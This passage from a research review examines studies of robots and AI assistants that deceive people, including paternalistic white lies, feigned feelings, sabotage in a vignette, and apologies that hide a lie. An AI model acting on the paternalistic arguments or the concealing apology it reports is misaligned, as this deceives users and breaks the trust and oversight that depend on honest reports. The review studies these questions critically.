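A true alternative to the false explanation was also popular. The teammate could say that the left and right parts of the building were not connected on the upper side of the map, although this wasn't the reason for the chosen route. When both teammates were human, more than half of participants approved and only 15% objected. Approval was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a human.

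A short true explanation was available and people liked it, which weakens the case for the lie. A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), still describes a use for white lies when the original explanation would take a human teammate too long to process. That argument holds only if no accurate summary is quick enough to process.

The wording of the questions probably made people more favourable. Participants judged whether it was fine to give untrue information "since it achieves greater teaming performance", so they had to take the benefit for granted. In a real search, a false report that an area is clear could leave victims undiscovered if the robot broke down before searching it. The groups were also small. With 50 people, a percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the apparent match between robots and humans could hide a sizeable difference.

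### The comparison with doctors

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare a robot that deceives its teammate with a doctor who hides things from a patient. A text attributed to Hippocrates advises doctors to conceal most things from the people they treat. The physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that patients have no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's bag. By a similar argument, a robot may have better information and more computing power than its partner, so it can decide how much of the truth the partner needs. Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that this is patronising.

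The history of medicine offers little encouragement for using deceptive robots. Support for hiding bad news has declined considerably among doctors and patients. Placebos, treatments with no known clinical effect, work only while patients trust the doctor, and that trust is likely to fade as people learn how often doctors use them. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm. Similarly, if members of a rescue team knew that their robot sometimes gave false reports, they might recheck every area and lose the time the lies were meant to save.

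Consent is another difficulty, because patients can't properly agree to treatment if the doctor has hidden relevant facts. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British court held a surgeon liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis. Members of a rescue team could agree in advance that their robot may mislead them in an emergency, but Chakraborti and Kambhampati doubt that anyone yet knows what such an agreement would look like, or what the legal consequences would be if the deception went wrong.

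They also point out that a patient depends on a doctor for a time and expects to regain independence by recovering. Some medical ethicists weigh the patient's right to the truth against the chance that hearing it would hinder that recovery. People who work with machines generally don't expect to become independent of them. A robot that misleads its partner to save time may make the team faster, but it doesn't make the partner less dependent on it.

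## Whether machines are judged by the same standard as people

Studies that put a person and a machine in the same role have so far produced conflicting results. In the surveys by Melo Cruz and colleagues, people were less willing to let a robot deceive a child in a game than to let a human do so. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's participants judged robots and humans in a rescue team almost identically.

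Some of the findings may conflict because researchers ask different questions. People can call a statement a lie and still think it was right to tell it, as many do with white lies. They can also find an act permissible but blame whoever did it when it turns out badly. So people might treat a machine like a person when they decide whether it lied, but not when they decide whether the lie was permissible or who is to blame.

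### Whether people call it deception

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed the checks. Participants read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. She is there in one version, but in the other she has just gone out, so Ken's statement is accidentally true.

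Ken's lie was not well meant, at least towards the guest, who got nothing from it. Kneer chose such a case because much of the research on deceptive robots had dealt with helpful deception. The experiment therefore shows whether people apply the word "lie" to robots, but not whether they forgive a robot's kind lie as readily as a human's.

The table gives the share of participants who agreed with each statement. The figures for intended and actual deception are calculated from Kneer's regression results.

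| Statement | Human, false claim | Robot, false claim | Human, accidentally true claim | Robot, accidentally true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

When the claim was false, people judged the robot and the human almost identically. When it was accidentally true, they were clearly less willing to say that the robot had intended to deceive and somewhat less willing to say that it had lied, though the second difference could be due to chance. A true statement doesn't look like a lie until you consider what the speaker was thinking, and some people may have hesitated to do that for a robot.

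The story made it easy to treat the robot as a liar. It gave the robot a human name, Ken, and described what Ken "thinks" and "knows", so readers didn't have to decide whether a machine has thoughts. People may be more sceptical about a real machine. Kneer mentions research in which people accepted that a machine's painting was art but would not say that the machine had wanted to make a painting.

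In a pilot study, Rosero and colleagues showed 345 people an early version of one of their three stories: the well-meant lie to Maria about her dead husband, the secret filming of a guest, or the pretence of pain at work. The deceiver was a robot for some readers and a human for others. The researchers asked everyone whether the behaviour was deceptive. The published counts leave out 12 people.

| Story | Deceiver | Yes | No | Not sure | Share saying yes |
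|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | Robot | 40 | 8 | 8 | 71% |
| Lie to Maria | Human | 23 | 13 | 19 | 42% |
| Secret filming | Robot | 39 | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Secret filming | Human | 33 | 14 | 9 | 59% |
| Pretended pain | Robot | 17 | 16 | 22 | 31% |
| Pretended pain | Human | 35 | 9 | 11 | 64% |

Readers were much more likely to call the lie to Maria deceptive when a robot told it. Rosero and colleagues report a chi-square value, which measures how far two sets of answers differ, of 7.3 for 112 people. The counts in the table add up to 111 people and give about 10.2. Both values are statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the true gap could be from about 12 to 47 percentage points.

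The researchers suggest that people may more readily believe that a robot is being deceptive because it isn't human. In the story about pain, however, readers called the human deceptive about twice as often as the robot. Perhaps they thought the human was shirking but took the robot's complaint of soreness as a figure of speech. The story was also unclear to many readers, and only 33 identified the pretended pain as the deceptive behaviour. Still, the results don't suggest that people are generally suspicious of robots.

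The share of people who found the secret filming deceptive was 11 points higher for the robot than for the human, but the difference was not significant. Rosero and colleagues take this to mean that people find such filming equally deceptive whoever does it. With 56 people in each group, however, the true gap could be as large as 28 points. The pilot therefore can't show that the gap between robot and human is different for the lie to Maria than for the filming.

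The main study casts some doubt on the size of the gap for Maria's story. Of the 169 people who read a revised version with only a robot, 55% called its behaviour deceptive, which is about halfway between the pilot's figures for the robot and the human. These readers approved of the robot's lie on average, but the pilot didn't ask about approval, and no comparable group rated the same lie from a human carer.

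### Whether people permit it

People judging Sarkadi and colleagues' workplace stories found deception by AI and human agents about equally permissible. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about −0.33 to 0.37 points out of 10, so a large average difference is unlikely.

The estimate combines all five stories, so it doesn't show that people apply equal standards in every situation. Participants could have been stricter about a machine that speaks for a government and more lenient about one that writes advertisements. People also expect a lawyer or a spokesperson to present one side of a case, and may not expect much candour from a person or a machine in that job, though they probably expect more from a nurse.

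Each participant judged only humans or only machines. Someone who gives a deceptive machine 7 out of 10 may mean that its behaviour is acceptable for a machine, and they might judge a person by a different standard. Asking the same people to judge both would make the comparison explicit, although some might then give matching answers to look consistent.

Other studies find differences. In text surveys by Melo Cruz and colleagues, people mostly gave the robot less leeway than the human. These surveys are among the few direct comparisons that involve deception for the target's own good.

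One study suggests that people may also give robots less freedom to act paternalistically. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Kunnari, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. In the stories used, a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants were more accepting of forced medication by a human nurse than by an advanced robot. They also preferred nurses, whether human or robot, who respected the patient's autonomy.

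Forced medication resembles a paternalistic lie because someone else decides what is good for the patient, though it involves no lie. If the result also applies to lies, people would forgive a human carer's paternalistic lie more readily than a robot's. It may not apply, because a robot that uses force on a patient is more frightening than one that tells a comforting story.

The wording of the question can change the answer even within one experiment. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) describes a study in which 195 students in China read about a runaway trolley that was about to kill five people. A railway worker or an AI program could divert it to another track, where it would kill one person instead. The students rated the agent's decision on 100-point scales.

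The students judged the AI's decision about as permissible as the human's, and about as wrong. But they rated the AI's conduct as less moral (53 against 62) and blamed it more (44 against 32), whether or not it diverted the trolley. A researcher who had asked only about permissibility would have concluded that people judge both by the same standard. In a version where the agent could stop the trolley by pushing someone off a footbridge, the students' judgments depended on what the agent did and not on whether it was an AI.

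According to the same paper, however, Malle and colleagues found that people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Komatsu and colleagues found no difference in how wrong people thought such acts were. These dilemmas involve killing, so the results are weak evidence about white lies, but they make it unlikely that people are generally stricter or more lenient with machines.

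### Who gets the blame

In the hotel experiment, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for the lie, and they blamed both more when the claim was false than when it was accidentally true. However, Kneer asked only how much blame Ken deserved, not about Mary, the hotel or the company that built the robot, so the experiment can't show whether a robot's lie makes people look for someone else to blame.

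In their main study, Rosero and colleagues asked readers whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. Of the 169 people who read about Maria, 36 (21%) named a programmer or developer, four named Maria's family or whoever had provided the robot, and 132 said nobody else was involved.

The answers were very different for the robot that secretly filmed a guest. Of that story's 161 readers, only 32 thought the robot was the sole deceiver, while 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the programmer or creator. The owner had an obvious use for the recordings, whereas the lie to Maria was meant to help her, so people may look for a human deceiver mainly when they can see who stands to gain.

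Someone who appears in the story is also easier to accuse. Maria's story never mentions a developer, so the 36 readers had to think of one themselves, although the question prompted them to look for other deceivers.

Rosero and colleagues conclude that people seem to hold developers responsible, but this goes beyond what they asked, which was who had been deceptive, not who was to blame. A reader could think that a developer had built a deceptive robot for Maria and still approve of it. Some readers also separated programming from deception. Of the 14 readers of Maria's story who mentioned the robot's programming or its inability to deceive, about six did not name another deceiver.

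Sarkadi and colleagues asked participants directly about responsibility. When the deceiver was an AI instead of a human, participants rated the beneficiary half a point less responsible. They did not shift that responsibility to the AI, which they rated 0.30 points less responsible than the human deceiver. This second difference could be due to chance, but the paper's discussion treats it as a finding.

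The machine's developers are the remaining candidates. The published regression results and sample averages imply approximate ratings for each party:

| Party | Human deceiver | AI deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| The deceiver | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| The beneficiary | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| The machine's developers | Not asked | 7.2 |

Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could hold one more responsible without holding another less so. The developers were rated at about 7, which is far more than the drop in the beneficiary's rating. It is therefore more accurate to say that using an AI added a responsible party than that it shifted blame. The human version had no equivalent question, such as one about the agency that trained the secretary. Such a question might also have lowered the beneficiary's rating.

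Even a small drop in responsibility could encourage people to leave awkward lies to machines. Rosero and colleagues describe research on "indirect action", in which someone acts through another party and is blamed less. In one experiment, students studying for an exam received harsh feedback. They blamed its source less when they thought it was an AI agent someone had programmed beforehand than when they thought it was an avatar a person was controlling live. Kneer likewise warns that people who use lying robots in marketing or political smear campaigns may get less blame than they deserve.

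The same could happen with kinder lies. If a care home had a robot tell residents that their dead relatives were coming to visit, families might hold the managers less responsible than if the staff had said it. No study has tested this. The secret-filming story suggests families might instead blame the managers more if the lies seemed to be for the home's convenience.

### Agent, tool or employee

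People may judge robots and humans alike because they treat a robot as a moral agent, meaning someone who can do right or wrong. That would explain why Kneer found that people describe a robot as lying and blame it much as they would blame a person. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they perceive it as having a mind. A robot that seems to think and plan should therefore be blamed more for a lie than a machine that seems to follow a script.

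But people may also blame a machine because doing so is convenient. As *It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out, blaming an AI does it no harm and doesn't risk harming an innocent person. Research has also found that people blame AI more when it suits their own interests. Equal blame for a robot and a human is therefore weak evidence that people think of the two in the same way.

Another explanation is that people see the robot as a tool that carries someone else's deception, or a "vessel", a term Rosero and colleagues borrow. This fits the secret filming well, because most readers attributed the deception to the owner rather than the robot. It fits the workplace stories less well. If the AI were only a tool, participants should have held the person who benefited from it more responsible for the deception, but they held that person less responsible.

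The tool explanation could still be right if people think the tool belongs more to its developers than to its user. The people who benefited in those stories had not ordered the deception. If an assistant lied on a user's explicit instructions, people might place most of the blame on the user, as they do when someone sends a false message by email.

Sarkadi and colleagues prefer to think of the machine as an employee, which participants may have thought "honest" in the sense of faithful to its duties. If people judge the job and care little about who does it, that would explain why permissibility didn't differ. The researchers also suggest that participants might hold a machine less responsible because a human could have chosen different work, whereas a marketing machine exists only to market.

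The study didn't test this explanation, and the research on nurses is evidence against it as a general explanation. Both the human and the robot nurse were following a doctor's order, but people were less accepting of the robot. Ken was also doing his job when he protected Mary from interruptions, but most people still said he had lied. Their answer doesn't quite contradict the explanation, since people can call something a lie and still find it acceptable.

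People may well use all three ideas, depending on what a story emphasises. Kneer's robot made its own decisions, Rosero's filming robot worked in someone else's house, and Sarkadi's machines had job titles. The results roughly follow these details. If emphasis does matter, reactions to a care robot that lies may depend on how its maker presents it. People may blame the robot itself if it is presented as a companion that understands Maria, but blame the family if it is presented as a device that follows their instructions.

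### Recent studies, other countries and age

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people the same white lie from a human and from an AI. The closest studies are about money, not lies. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States to study how appropriate people find the behaviour of language models that act for someone in two economic games. It also covered models that enforce fairness. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied whether people punish selfishness less when the selfish person had advice from an AI or a human.

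Evidence from different countries is also missing. Kneer, Sarkadi and colleagues, and Melo Cruz and colleagues all surveyed people in the United States. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compares how people in the United States, Japan and Germany blame humans and artificial agents, but it does not cover blame for lies. It describes earlier findings on blame as mixed and strongly dependent on context. In one study it cites, people judged AI systems less harshly than humans for breaking moral norms in real-life cases, but several others found that people blamed machines as much as humans or more.

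The students who blamed the AI more in the trolley dilemma were Chinese, but this doesn't show a cultural difference, because the American studies used different stories. Attitudes to white lies might also vary between countries for reasons unrelated to machines, so a useful comparison would need to test reactions to both human and machine liars in each country.

Age made no detectable difference in the studies that tested for it. In the main study by Rosero and colleagues, with participants aged 18 to 84, age did not significantly predict how deceptive people thought the robot was in any of the three stories. In the workplace study, with participants aged 21 to 66, permissibility ratings fell by about 0.01 points for each year of age, which is not significantly different from zero. At that rate, the ratings of people 30 years apart in age would differ by only about 0.3 points out of 10.

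These results don't show whether older people hold robots to a different standard from humans. Rosero and colleagues' main study had no human deceiver, and the workplace analysis combined the ratings of humans and machines. Older adults could be more forgiving of human liars and stricter with artificial ones, and the two tendencies would cancel out in the average. The question matters particularly for care robots because their users will often be much older than the survey participants, who were mostly in their thirties and forties.

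## What a discovered lie does to trust in the machine

People who approve of a robot's lie in a story might still stop believing a robot that lied to them. Some researchers therefore deceive people with actual machines and measure how much those people trust the machines afterwards.

*What Happens When a Robot Lies to You* (Rogers, 2024), a doctoral dissertation on robots that lie to benefit others, gives a reason to expect such lies outside the laboratory. Lying often helps people get on with each other, so a robot that learns social skills from people may learn to lie too.

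### How researchers measure the loss

In its fullest form, the usual experiment has four steps:

1. Participants meet the machine and rate how much they trust it.
2. The machine deceives them, for example by recommending the wrong card in a game.
3. They find out, either because events contradict the machine or because the experimenter tells them.
4. They rate their trust again, or make a choice that depends on it, such as whether to follow the machine's next suggestion.

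Many researchers use a shorter version, in which they skip the first rating and compare deceived participants with others whose machine was honest. Neither version separates the effect of the lie from the effect of receiving wrong information, which lowers trust in a machine whether or not the error was deliberate. To separate the two, an experiment would need another group whose machine makes an honest mistake with the same consequences.

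How people discover the lie also affects their trust in the machine. A participant who loses a game because of a robot's false tip has a grievance against the robot, while one who hears about the lie from a friendly researcher may see it as part of the experiment.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that separates performance trust (whether the robot seems reliable and competent) from moral trust (whether it seems ethical, transparent and benevolent). The benevolence scale is close to the benevolence-based trust that survived kind lies in experiments between humans, while the ethics and transparency scales are closer to integrity-based trust. A single overall rating could hide a gain on one scale and a loss on another.

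### What 16 studies found

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 studies from 2010 to 2023 of robots that deceive people on purpose. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.) They tried to exclude studies in which participants only watched or imagined somebody else being deceived. By their count, the 16 studies had 2,663 participants in total, but 1,565 of these were in a single study of how a robot's explanations affect blame and trust. Seven of the studies had fewer than 40 participants.

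The studies measured such different things that Esposito and colleagues decided against combining them statistically. The table shows six that illustrate the range.

| What the robot did | Participants | Trust in the robot | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave wrong tips in a memory card game | 37 | Lower | Wrong tips went with less willingness to follow later ones |
| Denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner | 14 | Lower | Seemed less friendly, kind and responsible |
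| Moved misleadingly to hide which target it was heading for | 60 | Lower | Seemed more intelligent and more entertaining |
| Awarded wins in a reaction game to whoever had lost most | 24 | Higher or lower, depending on whether honest rounds came before or after | No less willingness to play again after learning of the lie |
| Claimed to be excited about working with an exerciser, or to share their preferences | 92 and 121 in two studies | Higher than for a robot that made no such remarks | More repetitions of the exercise |
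| Reacted with delight even when people kept answering wrongly | 34 | Higher than for a screen that gave positive feedback | Less effort and frustration, same performance |

Trust fell in the first three cases, where the deception served the robot or nobody. It did not consistently fall in the other three, where the deception was supposed to benefit the user. The exercise robot scored higher than a robot with no social manner, and the robot with the delighted gesture scored higher than a screen. These comparisons don't show how either robot would have done against an equally friendly one that told the truth, so they don't support the conclusion that good intentions protect a robot from distrust.

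Most people who met the exercise robot also either thought it wasn't deceptive or found its deception acceptable. Those who thought it wasn't deceptive mainly pointed out that it was a machine. The study therefore shows what a robot can gain by feigning feelings when people don't treat this as a lie. It provides little evidence about what happens when someone feels lied to.

The reaction game comes closest to a well-meant lie that people later discover. The robot announced the winner of each round of whack-a-mole, and in its dishonest mode it shared out the wins among players who reacted fast enough. Players found it hard to tell the two modes apart, but they trusted the robot less when dishonest rounds followed honest ones and more when the order was reversed. The most suspicious players also tended to think the robot was malfunctioning, so some of them may have lost faith in its sensors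 rather than its honesty.

After the researchers revealed the lie, players were as willing as before to play again. They also accepted lying by this robot more readily than lying by robots in general. These results are encouraging for well-meant deception, but the players were 24 university students, and playing another round of whack-a-mole requires much less trust than believing what a robot says about medication.

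People may not recognise a machine's lie as one. In a study with 73 students, a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors in one of two ways. When it changed its hand after seeing the student's, students mostly took this as deliberate cheating. When it played fairly but announced the wrong result, they more often blamed a mistake or bad programming. Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging.

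Of the two, only the false announcement is strictly a lie, but it attracted less moral criticism. Something similar could happen with AI assistants, which already have a reputation for making things up. A user who catches an assistant in a white lie might conclude that it is unreliable and never consider that the lie was meant kindly. The user would then lose performance trust in the assistant rather than moral trust, and might learn of the good intentions only if they were explained.

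### Lies about the world and pretended feelings

*Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (Sætra, 2021) gives examples of three kinds of robot deception distinguished by the philosopher John Danaher. In external state deception, a robot misleads people about something outside itself, such as by forecasting rain when its data point to fine weather. In superficial state deception, it seems to have a feeling or ability that it lacks, such as sadness when it delivers bad news. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability it has, such as by turning its head away as if it couldn't see someone while its cameras keep recording.

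Danaher considers hidden state deception the most worrying kind and thinks pretended feelings are usually harmless. *It Is the Way You Lie* (Rossi, Falcone and Rossi, 2024) tested all three kinds of deception with 63 participants, who played a game with a robot assistant. Superficial deception, which includes pretended feelings, damaged trust and people's opinion of the robot more than either of the other kinds.

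This is surprising because the exercise robot's pretended enthusiasm seems to have raised trust. One possible explanation is that a cheerful greeting before a workout is ordinary courtesy, whereas a display of feeling during a game might come across as an attempt to influence the player. Another is that people noticed the display during the game more. The ranking is tentative because it comes from 63 people and one game, but it suggests that designers can't assume a show of sympathy is safer than a false statement of fact.

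When the care robot in the story about Maria tells her in a warm, concerned voice that her husband will be home soon, it deceives her about both her husband and its own concern. Sætra argues that the two kinds of deception about the robot itself, faking and concealing, can't be separated, because a robot that fakes empathy also conceals that it has none.

### What playful deception costs

In the ice cream experiment, the same people rated both enjoyment and trust, so the two can be compared directly. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and pulling it away before handing it over. The researchers built a robot arm that did the same with a model cone. Ninety people aged 18 to 66, who had not been told to expect tricks, received the cone twice, once directly and once after five tricks, in random order.

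The table gives the size of each change as partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings associated with the difference between the two handovers after excluding variation from other sources. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| What people rated | Change with tricks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
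| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Feeling of safety | Lower | 0.50 |

Of the five kinds of trust, reliability fell the most. This is hardly a moral complaint, since a robot that keeps pulling the cone away is unreliable at handing over cones. The fall in benevolence is more revealing, because people gave the robot less credit for meaning well even though its tricks were harmless and meant to amuse, and people enjoyed them. Helpful lies in the coin games between humans didn't have this effect, but those lies earned the beneficiary money, whereas the robot's tricks only delayed the customer's ice cream.

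The length of the teasing did not significantly affect the ratings, although the longest version lasted four times as long as the shortest. People who failed to get the cone felt about as safe as those who succeeded. The presence of tricks seems to have mattered, but not their number or outcome.

Whether the fun was worth the loss of trust depends on what people want from the robot. The researchers asked participants how much they would pay for an ice cream from it and found no overall difference between the handover with tricks and the direct one. The group with the longest tricks offered $9.87 after the tricks and $4.59 after the direct handover, but the offers varied so widely that this difference could easily be due to chance. The group with the shortest tricks offered slightly less after the tricks than after the direct handover.

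Participants gave all their ratings right after each handover, so the experiment can't show how long the distrust lasts. The data might show whether honesty can repair it, because about half the participants presumably had the honest handover second. If they trusted the robot as much after that handover as those who had it first, a single honest exchange was enough to restore their trust. The published analysis doesn't compare the two orders.

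### False praise for learners and patients

Losing some trust is easier to justify when a lie helps someone recover or learn than when it merely amuses. In the doctoral dissertation *The benefits of other-oriented robot deception in human-robot interaction*, Shim (2017) set out to build robots whose deception benefits the person deceived. Shim and Ronald Arkin's study of delighted gestures is the review's main evidence on false feedback.

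The study's 34 participants, whose average age was 69, did a task that combined movement and thinking. The robot sometimes responded truthfully and sometimes made a gesture of happy surprise even after more than two wrong answers. With the false feedback, people reported less frustration, time pressure and effort, and so a lighter workload, but their performance was no different.

The false praise made the task more pleasant without improving the results. This is still a benefit for older people who might give up a frustrating exercise, but the study doesn't show that they would have kept going for longer. The review nevertheless concludes that exaggerated praise or altered feedback led users to greater effort or persistence, and it suggests that robots could exaggerate praise to motivate patients. But the extra exercise repetitions in the review came from the robot that talked about its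 feelings and preferences, and the people who received false praise in the study reported making less effort.

A lighter workload could also be a bad sign if people made less effort because they thought they were already doing well. To find out, researchers would need to follow learners over several sessions and test them at the end without the robot.

Shim and Arkin's participants were unsure whether well-meant deception by robots was acceptable. They found it hard to respond to sweeping statements, such as "a robot should always be honest". Acceptance rose slightly when they were asked about a particular setting, such as education, medicine or search and rescue. But the wording of that question also included a guarantee that the deception would be "strictly used only to benefit humans", which no patient gets in practice. Part of the increase may be due to this guarantee rather than the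 setting.

### Whether a warning protects trust

A robot could tell people at the outset that it sometimes lies for their benefit. This would be more honest than lying without notice, and it might make discovering a lie less upsetting. But it might also make people distrust the robot before it has done anything wrong.

Kantwon Rogers and Ayanna Howard took up this idea in two conference papers, *When a Robot Tells You That It Can Lie* (2022) and the later *Exploring First Impressions of the Perceived Social Intelligence and Construal Level* (2022). The later paper examines the perceived social intelligence of robots that disclose their ability to deceive, and their construal level, which concerns how abstractly or concretely people think about something. First impressions can show the drawbacks of such a warning but not its benefit, which would appear only after a robot has lied and the person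 has found out.

There is reason to expect that warning users would help. Sætra argues that deception is a betrayal only where people expect the truth. In markets where buyers expect to haggle, for instance, a seller who names an inflated price betrays nobody. A warned user would be in a similar position. The order effect in the whack-a-mole game fits this idea, since trust fell when dishonest rounds disappointed people who had started with an honest robot.

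If users are warned that a robot sometimes lies, discovering a lie doesn't betray their trust, because the warning has already removed that trust. Suppose a robot admits that 5% of its answers are kind lies. The user can't tell which answers are false, so the other 95% become less believable too. Sætra gives the example of someone who always tells their partner that an outfit looks good. The partner may still trust them in general, but their opinion of outfits is no longer useful.

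The example also suggests how to limit the damage. A robot could say that it might flatter people about their cooking but will never lie about drug doses. Users who believed the promise would have reason to doubt its compliments but not its other statements. With only a vague warning that the robot may lie whenever it judges that best, they would not know which statements to trust. A warning of either kind is of little use to someone with late-stage dementia, who may not understand or remember it.

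A proper test would need four groups. Half the participants would hear the warning, then half of the warned and half of the unwarned would be lied to and discover the lie. Among people whose robot stayed honest, comparing the warned with the unwarned would show how much the warning itself lowers trust. Among people who were deceived, the same comparison would show whether the warning protected trust. Without both comparisons, researchers could credit the warning for a small loss of trust when people had little trust to lose.

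### Whether distrust spreads to other machines

One lie may do more damage if people hold it against machines in general. Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025), in *Scammed By Robots*, tested this with 48 people, mostly in their early twenties, who gambled for chocolate coins by trying to find the ace among three shuffled cards. A "dealer" robot played against the participant, and an "adviser" robot pointed to a card. Both robots looked like desk lamps.

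For half the participants, the adviser was right all ten times. For the others, it was right nine times and then wrong in the last round, which was double or nothing, so they lost all their winnings. The adviser and the dealer, both robots, then turned to each other and celebrated. Of the 18 people in this group who talked about the robots' intentions, 16 thought the adviser had been colluding with the dealer and two thought it had made a mistake.

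These participants also had more negative attitudes to robots in general. The published test results imply a gap of about one standard deviation on two of the questionnaire's three scales and 0.6 on the third, which is large for one bad tip. In interviews, 15 of the 20 who discussed robots in general were negative about them, compared with one of 22 in the other group.

The experiment shows how much harm a discovered deception can do, but this deception was hostile. The group with the honest adviser also won every chocolate coin it could, so the comparison mixes the effect of betrayal with the effect of losing. Heimann Saadon and colleagues measured attitudes while people were still upset, and they accept that the effect may have been temporary. A kind lie that caused no loss and wasn't followed by a victory dance would presumably do less harm.

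*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), a larger study, compared how blame spreads among AI systems with how it spreads among people, using two vignette experiments with 720 and 684 Americans. In one version, a human or AI assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software at work so that the damage would give it an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In a neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

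Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant's whole group was to behave immorally. In the first experiment, the group was assistants of the same kind. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and the ratings covered all AIs and all humans.

| Group that people rated | After the neutral act | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
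| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

When a chatbot or a human assistant behaved badly, the reputation of other chatbots or human assistants suffered, with no significant difference between the two. A chatbot's misconduct also damaged the reputation of all AIs, while a human assistant's had almost no effect on the reputation of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans.

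"Double standard" is a little strong. Even after the sabotage, people expected less immoral behaviour from AIs than from humans, so the AIs were losing a good reputation that humans never had. People already know a lot about other people, so they learn almost nothing new from one more bad colleague. They know less about AIs, and many AI products run on the same few models, so generalising from one to another is often reasonable. If an assistant tells white lies, other copies of it probably do too.

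The sabotage was selfish and did serious harm, so we can't assume that well-meant lies would have effects of the same size. None of the studies here measured whether a robot's well-meant lie lowers trust in other robots. It might not, since the whack-a-mole players were more willing to accept lying from the robot they had met than from robots in general.

### The argument about a culture of trust

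Sætra argues that deceptive robots could also make people trust each other less. Cooperation depends on most people expecting the truth from strangers most of the time. He describes two ways robots could weaken this expectation.

Deception by machines can reduce trust quickly through learning, and more slowly through changes in culture and eventually in evolution. Someone who trusts and is deceived will be more careful next time, and a society's level of trust depends on what its members have learned. The slower change involves signals that social robots use and people respond to without thinking, such as eye contact or a sad face. If machines use these signals to mislead, the signals become less informative, and people who ignore them do better than people who respond. Sætra thinks this could happen even if nobody notices the deception. He holds designers and owners responsible for the deception,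 because he regards a robot as a tool that humans use to deceive.

The experiments support the first part of this argument, that people learn from a deceptive robot and apply the lesson to other robots. There is much less evidence that they also apply it to people. Heimann Saadon and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became more compliant with another human after two robots left them out of a ball game. This is some evidence that treatment by robots can affect how people later deal with each other, but it doesn't show that they trust each other less.

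Sætra's own examples also give a reason to doubt that deceptive robots would make people trust each other less. People expect pretence from actors, bluffing from card players and inflated prices from market traders, yet they still trust their friends. They might learn to doubt care robots in the same way, without becoming more suspicious of nurses. White lies between humans are also common, and by Sætra's account people still trust each other by default. He accepts that prosocial lies can smooth relationships and even increase trust in some games, and he calls for empirical research on how much robot deception affects trust.

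A defender of the argument could point to how many people machines talk to, which is also part of Anthropic's case against white lies. People also may not keep robots in a separate category if robots become part of ordinary conversation. A laboratory session can't settle this. Researchers would have to follow households or care homes for months, some with a robot that tells kind lies and some with one that doesn't, and measure how much people trust each other as well as the robot.

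Some loss of trust in robots might be healthy. Sætra notes that people sometimes follow a robot's bad advice against their own judgment, and a person who has caught a robot lying may be less likely to do so. He recommends teaching the public how robots deceive, partly to protect people and partly to reduce demand for deceptive ones. But people who learn to doubt robots will probably doubt the honest ones too, unless they can tell which robots deceive.

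## Apologies and the repair of trust after a robot's lie

A robot caught in a lie can apologise, deny it, explain it or promise to do better. In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) describe these as the four usual forms of trust repair. Most research on trust repair by robots concerns mistakes, but in *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested repair after a deliberate lie, using a driving simulation with 341 people online and 20 in person.

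### A false warning on the way to hospital

Participants first answered questions about how much they trusted the robot. They then read that they were rushing a friend to hospital in a car with a robot assistant, and that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the assistant said its sensors had detected police ahead. It advised them to stay under the 20 mph speed limit and warned that the journey would take much longer if they didn't.

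The simulation recorded the participants' speed as they drove. At the end, they read a message saying that there had been no police on the way and that they had asked the assistant why it gave them false information. Each participant then read one of five replies and answered the questions about trust again.

| The assistant's reply | Apologises | Admits deceiving the driver |
|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry that I deceived you." | Yes | Yes |
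| A more emotional apology, which asks the driver to forgive the deception | Yes | Yes |
| An apology with a reason: the driver seemed emotionally unstable and might have driven recklessly, and deceiving them seemed the best way to slow them down | Yes | Yes |
| "I am sorry." | Yes | No |
| "You have arrived at your destination." | No | No |

None of the replies fully restored trust. A bare "I am sorry" restored more trust than any of the three apologies that admitted the deception. Of those three, the one that gave a reason worked best among people who were told outright that the robot had deceived them.

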